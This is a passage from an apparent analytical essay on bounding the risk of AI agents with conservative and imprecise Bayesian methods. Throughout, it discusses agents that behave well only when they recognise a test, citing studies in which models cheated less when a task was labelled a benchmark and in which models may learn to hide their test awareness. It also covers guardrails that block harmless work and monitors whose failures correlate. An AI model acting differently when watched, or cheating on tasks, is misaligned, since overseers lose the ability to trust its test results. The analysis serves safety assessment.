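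The tests-only theory assumes that an agent can recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the card, 43% of audit transcripts reached the threshold on a score for treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice.

### Evidence that could separate them

The agent's first real task would separate the two theories, since they predict opposite outcomes. A milder version of the theory, in which the agent causes harm in one real task out of ten, would take longer to refute. If this version had a probability of 99.9% after the tests, it would take about 67 harmless real tasks to bring it down to even odds. But if it were true, the chance of 67 harmless tasks in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000. Learning this way is acceptable for mistakes that people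 can correct, but not for a catastrophe. It also wouldn't help against an agent that waits until its millionth real task to cause harm.

Developers can compare how deployed models behave in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this for six models at OpenAI, looking at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in tests than in comparable real situations, which is the opposite of what the theory that models behave well only in tests predicts. This is reassuring about common decisions, but it is much weaker evidence about a rare, harmful act, which could be missing from both samples.

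An experimenter can also change what an agent believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. If the agent is always harmless, the change should make no difference. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment, but this kind of evidence can distinguish the theories, and here it supports the more worrying one.

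By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Researchers who check only whether an agent suspects a test could therefore miss the effect of what it believes the test measures.

Evidence about an agent's internal workings doesn't depend on how the agent chooses to behave. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could tell test prompts from prompts in real use. The tests-only theory requires the model to represent this difference, but a model could represent it without acting on it. Finding no such representation would count heavily against the theory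 if the method was good enough to detect one.

Suppose there is a 10% probability that an agent is harmless only in tests, and otherwise it is always harmless. After 10,000 clean tests the probability is still 10%, because both theories predict clean tests. An inspection for a hidden rule that makes the agent behave differently in tests can change it. If the inspection would detect the rule 90% of the time when it exists and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't, a negative result multiplies the odds that the agent is harmless only in tests by 0.10/0.95, which reduces the probability from 10% to about 1.2%.

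A critic can respond with a theory in which the agent also hides the rule from the inspection. This response has some basis, because Apollo Research (2026) warns that models may get better at concealing their awareness of tests as they become more capable. The negative result doesn't count against the new theory. But adding a requirement to a theory can't make it more probable. Each independent kind of check therefore leaves the critic with a smaller part of the original 10%, though how much smaller is again a judgement about the prior.

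OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, simulated deployment, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and use. If an agent couldn't distinguish a simulation from real work, it would lack the cue that the tests-only theory relies on, and its behavior on simulated tasks would be fair evidence about its behavior on real ones.

### Sets of priors that never learn

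If we start with the set of all priors, a record without failures never narrows the range of estimates for the failure rate, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Excluding dogmatic priors, which assign all their probability to a single failure rate, is not enough to solve it.

James Joyce considered requiring every prior in the set to give some weight to every range of rates and to have an initial estimate within fixed limits, such as 1% and 99%. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* proves that these two restrictions don't work. The proof uses beta priors, which behave like a record of imaginary tasks. A beta prior with an initial estimate t and the weight of N imaginary tasks gives an estimate of tN/(N + n) after n clean tasks.

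With an initial estimate of 50% and a weight of two tasks, the prior is uniform, and 10,000 clean tasks lower the estimate to 1 in 10,002. With a weight of 10,000 tasks, the same record lowers the estimate from 50% to only 25%, and with a weight of a billion, the estimate stays above 49.999%. The two restrictions limit the initial estimate t but not the weight N, so however long the clean record, the set contains a prior whose estimate has hardly changed. The upper end of the interval stays at 99% while the lower end falls from 1% towards zero, so the evidence makes the interval wider.

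This is compatible with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Two people who hold different beta priors from this set each expect their opinions to merge eventually. But because the set is infinite, it can include priors whose holders have barely begun to agree, however much evidence they have seen.

Learning becomes possible if we limit the sum of the beta priors' two parameters, α and β, because that sum is the weight N. Vallinder suggests limiting their ratio instead, but this can't be right, because the ratio fixes only the initial estimate. Walley's model fixes the sum, written s, at a small number. This is why 10,000 clean tasks bring the model's upper end down to 1 in 5,001.

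Someone still has to justify the limit on N. Joyce used a set so that beliefs would not go beyond the evidence, and before there is any evidence, nothing rules out a stubborn prior. Joyce accepts this consequence in cases of extreme ignorance, because if you know nothing about a coin, you also don't know how its results should change your opinions about it.

Vallinder argues that inertia is much harder to accept once we see how widespread it would be. A person who began life with every prior the evidence allowed would assign a probability interval from 0 to 1 to every claim that their evidence neither proved nor refuted, including well-supported scientific theories. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* concludes that people who want beliefs to reflect only the evidence seem to have to either accept inertia or give up some of that ideal to avoid it.

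A defender can point out that someone with a single stubborn prior learns just as slowly. Vallinder replies that this person can choose a less stubborn prior, but someone who must include every prior compatible with the evidence has to keep the stubborn ones.

The objection is strong against that requirement, but not against sets of priors in general. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of these sets, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve it with constraints on the set as a whole. *Merging of opinions under uncertainty* (2010) extends Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to people who assess risks cautiously over several priors, and proves that, under its assumptions, their assessments converge. A regulator who builds a set from the priors of actual disputants has no reason to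 add a prior with the weight of a billion imaginary tasks, unless one of the disputants defends it.

Another remedy is to discard every prior under which the evidence was too improbable. We can start with every prior over constant failure rates and discard those that gave the evidence a probability below 5%. Under any prior that remains, the probability of harm on the next task is at most 3 in 10,000, the same as the 95% confidence bound.

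Vallinder objects that the result of such a rule can depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and that the rule may eliminate every prior. The result can also depend on how the evidence is grouped. If the assessor applied the 5% cutoff after every 1,000 tasks, priors that are certain of a rate just under 3 in 1,000 would remain after all ten rounds, so the same clean record would support a bound ten times weaker. The cutoff also would not eliminate the tests-only theory, because that theory gave the clean record a probability of 100%.

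### When news makes an interval wider

Evidence can also turn an exact probability into an interval. Suppose we know nothing about a claim G, so its probability is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Someone flips a fair coin that has nothing to do with G, and you hold a ticket that pays $100 if the two "match", meaning the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false.

Before you see the coin, the probability of a match is exactly 50% under every prior. If a prior gives G a probability of p, the probability of a match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, and p cancels out. If the coin lands heads, there is a match only if G is true, and if it lands tails, only if G is false. Once you see either result, the probability of a match ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the prior. Statisticians call this widening "dilation", and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman began a detailed study of its mathematics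 in 1993.

Dilation can make people avoid free information. Suppose you may exchange the ticket for $40 at any time. Under the worst-case rule, you keep the ticket until you see the coin, because its expected value is $50 under every prior. Once you see the coin, the ticket's lowest expected value is zero, so you take the $40. You can work this out in advance, so you would pay up to $10 not to look. Someone with a single prior would never pay to avoid information that could only help them choose.

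Critics such as the philosopher Roger White regard dilation as a defect of sets of priors. You know beforehand that your interval will be 0 to 1 however the coin lands. If that interval is right after either result, it is hard to see why it isn't right beforehand.

Defenders can reply that you do learn something from the coin. You learn which claim your ticket now depends on, and you know nothing about that claim. Nielsen and Stewart point out that the same thing happens between two people with single priors. If one gives G a probability of 10% and the other gives it 90%, they agree that a match has a probability of 50%. After heads, one gives a match a probability of 10% and the other gives it 90%. Neither has made a mistake. They already disagreed about G before the toss, but that disagreement didn't affect the probability they gave a match until they saw the coin.

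A safety case can have the same structure. In the earlier guardrail example, nobody knows whether the 1% of tasks on which the guardrail fails are the 1% in which the agent proposes something harmful. The probability that the guardrail fails on a given task is exactly 1%. Learning whether the agent has just proposed something harmful widens that figure to an interval in both cases, from 0 to 100% if it has and from 0 to about 1.01% if it has not.

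An assessor would be wrong to keep quoting 1% after the agent proposed something harmful, and the wide interval is a good reason to send the action to a human reviewer. Dilation seems much less strange here than with the coin, because a safety engineer should worry about the unknown connection.

Refusing to look at the coin is still a fault, but it is the same failure to keep to a good plan seen in Ellsberg's urn example. A regulator can avoid it by publishing, before an audit, what it will do after each possible result.

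### Brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), by Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan, proves that in many problems with continuous data, an arbitrarily small change to a prior and model can produce almost any posterior conclusion. Two people with almost identical priors and models could therefore see the same data and reach opposite conclusions, and collecting more data may not help.

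In the running example, suppose the record includes the duration of each task to the nearest millisecond, and an ordinary theory gives any particular duration a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so it gives the full list of 10,000 durations a probability of at most 1 in 10^30,000. Now suppose we move one billionth of the prior to a theory that predicts exactly the durations that occurred, no harm in any of these tasks, and harm on the next one. The old and new priors differ by at most one billionth in total variation. But because the new theory predicted the record perfectly, Bayes' rule favours it over everything else by a factor of at least 10^29,991. The posterior probability of harm on the next task is now practically 100%.

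Nobody could have written down this theory before seeing the durations. An assessor who fixes the list of theories before testing begins can therefore exclude any theory that a critic makes up to fit the results. The problem remains if the assessor instead defines the set of priors as everything within a small total variation distance of a favoured one, because that set includes priors with made-up theories.

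Coarse data also make the result less sensitive to small changes in the prior. Owhadi and colleagues found that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, although rounding continuous data very finely doesn't remove the problem. A small change can shift the result by roughly the prior weight moved, divided by the probability that the original prior gave to the data. If the record says only whether each task was harmful, a uniform prior gives 10,000 clean tasks a probability of 1 in 10,001. Moving a billionth of the prior to the tests-only theory then raises the probability of harm on the first real task from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000. For the optimist, who gave the clean record a probability of about 90%, the same change adds about one in 900 million.

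The choice of distance also matters. Two priors can be close in total variation even if a theory has zero weight under one and a weight of one in a billion under the other. Suppose we require instead that no theory's weight differ by more than 1% of its value. Then no posterior probability can differ by more than about 2% of its value, whatever the data. This requirement is much stricter, because both people must give nonzero weight to the same theories.

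When the unknown is a whole curve or distribution rather than a few numbers, the posterior can fail to settle on the truth even if the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of it. QuantEcon describes a 1986 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who found this failure when estimating a location with an unknown distribution of errors. A world model learned from data may contain many unknowns of this kind, so its designers can't assume that a broad prior and a large amount of data will be enough to find the truth.

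## How much testing and refusal conservative bounds cost

If evidence can't settle a dispute about the prior, an assessor can still guard against the worst prior that anyone might defend. This requires more testing before a system goes into use and blocks more harmless actions afterwards.

### Miles and demands

In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues asked how far a driverless car must go without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. The classical confidence bound requires 275 million miles, regardless of prior beliefs about the car. Under conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the answer depends on the assessor's prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The table shows their results for 10% and 90% prior confidence, and what their formula gives for two other cases.

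| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

CBI requires less testing than the classical method if the assessor starts out more than about 50% confident. At 95%, no testing is needed, and the certificate reflects only what the assessor already believed.

The number of clean tasks needed rises steeply as the claimed rate approaches the rate that the assessor already has confidence in. If the assessor is 90% sure that the agent in the running example causes harm in at most 1 task in 100,000, showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 8,300 clean tasks, compared with 30,000 by the classical method. Showing that it is at most 1.1 in 100,000 takes about 750,000, compared with 270,000.

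Salako and Muhammad compare CBI with a single prior. Their example is software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system, and the claim is that it has a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands correctly. Under a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. For CBI, they keep only the weights that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below 1 in a million, between that and a second boundary, and above the second boundary. CBI then requires between 39,294 and 46,861 demands, depending on the second boundary. An assessor who can defend those three weights but not the full uniform prior therefore has to do 8 to 10 times as much testing.

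Software updates can require more testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a company that changes its car's software after 69 million clean miles. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further driving. With a 1% doubt, it needs about 19 million more miles. With a 20% doubt, their formula gives about 177 million, far more than the first version needed.

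Driving the old version for longer doesn't remove this doubt, and eventually makes it worse. The worst prior gives some weight to a case where the old version almost never fails and the new one is only just too dangerous. A very long failure-free record for the old version fits that case better than any other.

### What one failure costs

Suppose the limit is stricter, at about 4 fatal accidents per billion miles. With 90% prior confidence, CBI requires about 186 million miles without a fatality. After a single fatality, Zhao and colleagues put the total at 3.88 billion miles, about 21 times as many. With a uniform prior, the requirement rises only from 727 million to 1.15 billion miles.

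As in the running example, the fatality moves the 90% to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, here 1 in 10^15 per mile. If the assessor had set the minimum at 1 in 10^12, the total would fall from 3.88 billion to about 2.2 billion miles. No road test could distinguish these two minimum rates, so the assessor has to choose one from general knowledge about tyres and engines, and that choice changes the total by about 1.7 billion miles.

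Sometimes no amount of testing is enough. In the shutdown example, one failure raises the total number of test demands needed to between about 52,000 and 63,000 if the second boundary is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the boundary is 1 in 1,000, the software can never pass. The worst prior had put the lowest range's probability at a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and the lowest remaining rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the probability of handling 46 demands is 95.5%, short of the required 99%. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative because, in their view, the method has only exposed a possibility that the assessor's evidence never excluded.

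A safe system can also fail the test by bad luck. Under the classical 95% test, which allows no failures, a system exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. A system twice as safe as required passes 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe passes 74% of the time. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a system much safer than the regulator requires.

Betschinske and colleagues note that demanding more confidence lengthens the test and makes safe systems more likely to fail it. Going from 67% confidence, the level in the car standard's example, to 99% makes the test about 4.2 times as long. It also raises the chance that a system ten times as safe as required will fail, from about 10% to 37%. Allowing one failure reduces this problem. At 95% confidence, such a test is 58% longer than one that allows no failures, but the system that is ten times as safe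 as required passes 92% of the time.

### Using a worst prior for the wrong question

The worst prior depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one claim's worst prior for another leads to unjustified optimism.

The running example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an assessor has only 10% prior confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. For the claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts the other 90% just above 1 in 1,000. If the assessor reuses this prior after 10,000 clean tasks, the predicted chance of harm on the next task is about 1 in 96,000. The true worst case is 1 in 8,300, more than eleven times as high. The reused prior looks very pessimistic but gives a low prediction because the clean record nearly rules out rates above 1 in 1,000, leaving almost no probability there.

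The reverse error is just as bad. The worst prior for the next task puts the 90% at about 2.2 in 10,000. Using it to check the claim that the rate is at most 3 in 10,000 would give 100% confidence, because this prior gives no weight to any higher rate. The true worst-case confidence is 67%. A safety case therefore needs a separate worst-case calculation for each claim.

### When a longer clean record counts against a system

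All the figures so far depend on the assumption that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow the assessor to doubt this. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If that probability is higher than the failure rate, failures tend to come in runs.

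Suppose someone is 90% sure that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and also thinks there is a 1% chance that the test results are positively correlated. In the worst case, the correlation is complete, so the agent either passes every test or fails every test. The table applies the model to the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

| Clean tasks | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
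|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 300,000 | over 99.99% | 82% |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

A long run of tests without failures at first strengthens the case for safety, but eventually undermines it. If the failure rate were 1 in 100,000 and tasks failed independently, a million clean tasks in a row would have a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. If the test results were completely correlated, a clean run of any length would be nearly certain. At some point, uninformative tests become the better explanation for the clean record. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be unusually easy, or that whoever checks the results may be missing failures.

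A few scattered failures can then leave the assessor more confident than a clean record would, because a failure followed by a success rules out complete correlation. The collapse also doesn't happen if the 90% is on a failure rate of exactly zero, since a clean record is as likely from a perfect agent as it is under complete correlation. Confidence instead levels off at 98.9% as testing continues.

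The 0.4% is a worst case that few people would believe. But it shows that a small doubt about independence can matter more than the parties' entire disagreement about the prior over failure rates, and that running the same kind of test for longer won't remove that doubt.

### From one task to a million

When an assessor kept 90% of the uniform prior and left 10% open, the highest probability of harm on the next task after 10,000 clean ones was 4.7 in 10,000. That sounds reassuring for one task. Over many tasks the interval becomes almost useless:

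| Further tasks | Lowest probability of at least one harmful act | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 in 100 million | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 9 in a million | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 4.5 in 10,000 | 96% |
| 1 million | 9 in 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The critic can choose a different failure rate for each row. Over a million tasks, a rate slightly above 1 in 100,000 makes harm practically certain, and 10,000 clean tasks are hardly any evidence against a rate that low.

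A prior probability that the agent is perfect helps conservative bounds only to a limited extent. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the agent can never cause harm and doesn't specify how the remaining 10% is spread over possible failure rates. After 10,000 clean tasks, the probability of harm somewhere in the next million could still be as high as 9.5%. Salako and Muhammad show that, as the number of future demands grows, the guaranteed probability of surviving them all shrinks to the lowest posterior probability that the software is perfect. Here that is 90%, the same as before testing. The optimist, who spreads the 10% uniformly over all failure rates, gets a probability of harm of about 1 in 90,000 for the same million tasks. Nearly all of that reassurance comes from the uniform spread rather than the 90%.

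To keep the total risk over a million tasks below 1%, the failure rate per task must be about 1 in 100 million, and showing that with the classical method takes about 300 million clean tasks. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot feasibly establish the failure rates expected of life-critical software, and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. At 95% confidence, showing that an airliner meets the limit of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of clean testing, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

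A developer can shorten this testing by running many copies of an AI agent at once. Ten thousand copies that each finish a task every minute would complete 3 billion tasks in about seven months. The harder problem is finding 3 billion tasks that are different enough to count as independent and similar enough to real work. Better statistics won't help much. Salako and Muhammad accept that, for such low rates, even CBI needs prior beliefs that strongly influence the answer.

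### Bounds on parts that share a cause

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by adding a second safeguard. If two monitors each miss 1 harmful action in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in a million. Suppose instead that both are built on the same language model, and that 1 harmful action in 10,000 takes a form this model never detects. Each monitor still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but both miss about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the rate expected if their misses were independent. Betschinske and colleagues therefore allow car makers to take credit for redundancy only if the redundant parts have no shared way of failing, or if the statistical model accounts for it. They add that establishing this usually requires full knowledge of how the system works inside.

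Uncertainty about the failure rate can make failures correlated, just as a shared cause can. Suppose two copies of the agent have the same unknown failure rate, and their failures would be independent if we knew it. After 10,000 clean tasks, the optimist gives each copy a 1 in 900 million chance of causing harm on its next task. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 800,000 trillion for harm from both, but the correct figure under the optimist's prior is about 1 in 4.5 trillion, which is 180,000 times as high. This is because harm from one copy would show that the agent isn't perfect, which would greatly raise the optimist's estimate of the risk from the other.

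Multiplication does work along a chain, where each probability already takes the previous step into account. The car standard bounds the rate of missed obstacles by multiplying how often an obstacle appears by how often the car misses one that is there. Each factor can have its own confidence bound, and the permitted errors add up, so 97.5% confidence in each factor is enough for 95% confidence in the product.

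### The exploding bandit

Testing is a burden on developers before approval. A guardrail is also a burden while the system runs, because it blocks actions that would have been harmless. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues measured this second burden in a simulated game with ten levers.

Each lever carries a visible list of ten random zeros and ones. A hidden list of the same length determines the rewards for all the levers. A lever's reward averages one point for every position in which both lists have a one, but varies randomly from pull to pull. Because the levers share the hidden list, the agent learns something about all of them from each pull. The theories are the 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally probable.

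The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at about the average reward expected from the best lever. The highest-reward levers are therefore also the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every lever.

The researchers compared four guardrails, each of which rejects a lever if its estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold:

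- One cheats by using the true theory.
- One uses the average over the posterior.
- One uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, as in the theorem for independent data.
- One uses the most alarming theory in the plausible set, whose size depends on the cutoff α.

Over 10,000 episodes, the last guardrail's behaviour depended strongly on α. With α near zero, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Loosening the rejection threshold didn't help much, because the most alarming theory exaggerated the danger of nearly every lever. With α near 1, it rejected very little and the machine often exploded. The agent earned more reward, but at the loosest settings so many episodes ended early that its reward began to fall. At intermediate values of α, this guardrail did about as well as the one that used the posterior average,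 with sometimes fewer explosions and sometimes more. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as cautious as the plausible set with a very low α.

The theorem is informative only for small values of α, which give more cautious estimates. The true list has a prior weight of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000. With larger values of α, the estimated risk was still at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the safer levers. For levers with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail can therefore underestimate the risk of dangerous actions even if most of its estimates are high enough.

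Even the cheating guardrail let many episodes end in an explosion when its threshold was 10%. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%, so the threshold has to account for the number of actions as well as the danger of each.

This game exaggerates how much caution sacrifices, because reward and danger are the same quantity in it. Caution can sacrifice less in practical tasks. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports on 300 runs of a coding agent with a set of 15 learned guardrails. In 129 runs, the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that the agent took without them, and in 100 of those the agent still finished all its harmless work. The agent left some harmless work unfinished in 55 runs, and in 26 of these there was no gain in safety. Often the agent gave up after a guardrail stopped it, although it could safely have continued with the rest of the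 task. These guardrails come with no bound on the probability of harm, so the figures measure the work lost to blocking alone. Guaranteeing a bound would probably mean losing more.

### Agents that ask for help

An overcautious agent needs an alternative to stopping. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives it a mentor, which could be a person or a known safe program. At each step, the agent collects its world models, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If that worst-case reward is zero for every plan, the agent lets the mentor decide. It may also do so if the mentor would do much better according to a world model and a model of the mentor, both drawn at random from the agent's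 beliefs.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety result covers any event in a broad class, and nobody has to define the event in advance. If the event has never happened, a large enough β makes it very likely that the agent will not be the first to cause it.

The proof uses a world model that matches the truth until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, so nothing the agent sees before the event can be evidence for the truth over this model. As long as the agent still considers this model, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

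The guarantee requires a high β. If that gloomy model has a prior weight of one in a billion, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider all but 1 part in 100 billion of its posterior. As in the dispute about α, nobody knows the weight. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so the guarantee that stops the agent from causing an unprecedented disaster also stops it from producing an unprecedented cure, unless its mentor produces one first.

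The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar matters. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and another worth half a point. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time. But the performance results apply only in the long run, and they don't limit how long the agent takes to catch up or how often it asks the mentor along the way. The ideal agent also needs far too much computation to build.

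Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make progress on the first problem. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes that a very large loss is possible. If that loss is 1,000, a scheme with a 1 in 500 chance of causing it loses 2 points on average, more than any reward could make up for. An agent that has been doing well therefore becomes wary of novel schemes, and a mentor takes control whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall per step against its best mentor tends to zero, and that it explores under a mentor's guidance less and less often.

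Without a mentor, a cautious agent may have to give up all the benefits of acting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which is reasonable only if no mistake is irreparable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can either act or abstain, and whose possible losses have no limit, so a single careless experiment can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from anything the agent has seen before, it has no safe way to learn, and its best policy is to abstain every time.

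### Refusing a safe system

Abstaining is harmless only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. A driverless car on a motorway, for example, can't decline to choose an action. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent needs a conservative default action, and that the guardrail's threshold needs a separate analysis when abstaining is itself risky.

The same is true of the regulator who decides whether to allow the car. If it is a hundred times safer than human drivers, every billion miles that people drive in its place leads to about 11 extra fatal accidents. If it is ten times as dangerous, every billion miles it drives leads to about 98 extra ones. On those figures alone, a regulator who was more than about 90% sure that the car was the safe kind would expect approval to prevent more fatal accidents than it caused.

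The 95% confidence requirement doesn't take these numbers into account. The worst prior for that requirement puts all the doubt just above the human accident rate, where approving the car by mistake would do almost no damage. A regulator could instead use the highest expected accident rate over all the priors that fit the assessor's beliefs, for which Zhao and colleagues also give a formula. With 90% prior confidence, about 3.6 million clean miles bring that rate down to the human level, compared with 69 million to meet the 95% requirement. With 10% prior confidence, it takes about 100 million instead of 476 million. Much of the testing that conservatism appears to require in this case therefore comes from requiring 95% confidence rather than limiting the expected accident rate.

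Under the less demanding standard, after 3.6 million clean miles, the worst prior still gives about a 4% probability that the car is 26 times as dangerous as a human driver. A regulator could reasonably accept this risk if it watched the fleet closely and could withdraw approval after the first few accidents. When the harm would be irreversible, withdrawing approval afterwards would be useless. Refusing approval means only that people go without the benefits while testing continues, and a regulator with a safe alternative has good reason to accept that loss.

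## Who decides which priors count

If a regulator judges a driverless car by its highest expected accident rate over a set of priors, someone has to choose the set. Every method described so far needs someone to fix a quantity that testing can't supply, such as the cutoff α in a guardrail, the 90% prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference, or the weight s in Walley's model. Critics of sets of priors say this leaves the dispute unsettled, because the boundaries of a set are as arbitrary as a single prior and whoever chooses them decides the verdict.

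### Arbitrary edges

The tests-only theory gives the critics a good example. Suppose a regulator requires the probability of harm on the first real task to be below 1 in 1,000, and the agent has completed 10,000 clean tests. Every prior in the regulator's set gives some weight to the tests-only theory and spreads the rest uniformly over constant failure rates. If the set allows the theory a weight of up to 8 in 100 million, the upper end of the interval is 0.9 in 1,000 and the agent passes. If the set allows up to 10 in 100 million, the upper end is 1.1 in 1,000 and the agent fails, yet nobody has grounds for preferring one limit to the other.

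Assigning probabilities to the priors doesn't resolve an assessor's uncertainty about which ones belong in the set, because it combines them into a single prior. For example, an assessor who gives equal weight to the uniform prior and the optimist's has a prior with 45% on a failure rate of zero. Using a collection of possible sets doesn't resolve the uncertainty either, because the assessor would have to defend the limits of that collection in the same way.

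Still, an arbitrary boundary matters only if moving it could change the verdict. In the earlier case where a critic redistributes part of the uniform prior over constant failure rates, the upper end of the range stays below 1 in 1,000 until the critic controls about 98% of the prior. The assessor's choice to leave 10% or 90% open is arbitrary, but the agent passes either way. So the regress objection defeats only some safety claims, and an assessor can calculate which.

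### Letting the disputants set the edges

One reply to the objection is to ask named parties, such as the developer, an independent laboratory and a critic, for their priors and build the set from those. Its edges then reflect a real disagreement instead of being invented.

That disagreement is very wide for AI risk as a whole. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts' and forecasters' estimates of extinction risk differed by about a factor of eight. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records, gave a median of 0.12%.

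The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes the exercise in its subtitle as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

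Bayes' rule explains part of this stubbornness. In odds, the concerned group's 20% is about 200 times as high as the sceptics' 0.12%. If both groups agree on how strongly a result points to catastrophe, they multiply their odds by the same factor and remain 200 times apart. Evidence that favoured catastrophe by 1,000 to 1 would take the sceptics to 55% and the concerned group to 99.6%. They would then agree in practice, but few questions that resolve by 2030 could provide evidence that strong.

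People also disagree significantly about what the evidence means, even when they accept the same measurements of AI's research abilities. For this reason, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed eight experts and ten forecasters on what would follow if AI began to speed up AI research. A set of priors that all use the same likelihood for each result would leave out this disagreement.

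Some of the dispute is about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted that the two groups agree more over the long run. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or another severe setback for humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But a safety case for next year's model can't use this agreement, because a risk spread over a thousand years implies very little about any particular year.

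Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey, shows the two groups converging on a different question: how important AI will be by 2040. The panel used a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. But the scale measures the size of AI's impact, not the probability of harm, so two people who give the same rating can still disagree completely about whether AI will kill anyone.

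The figures also depend on exactly what people are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on this panel because one question asked members to predict what the panel would later conclude, and the report presented their answers as ordinary forecasts. If professional forecasters and survey designers can mishandle a percentage, a regulator shouldn't expect anyone to state reliably whether the tests-only theory should get a probability of 8 or 10 in 100 million.

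Asking named parties for their priors therefore makes the edges of the range less arbitrary, but it shifts the dispute to who should be asked. Under the worst-case rule, the most pessimistic member alone decides the outcome. A critic can block a system just by stating a higher weight, and a developer who picks the panel can leave that critic out.

Disagreement on this scale doesn't always prevent a decision. If the limit for existential risk by 2100 were 0.1%, both groups would say the world was over it, because even the sceptics put the risk at 0.12%. If the limit were 1%, only the sceptics would say the world was under it.

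### One pooled prior or the whole spread

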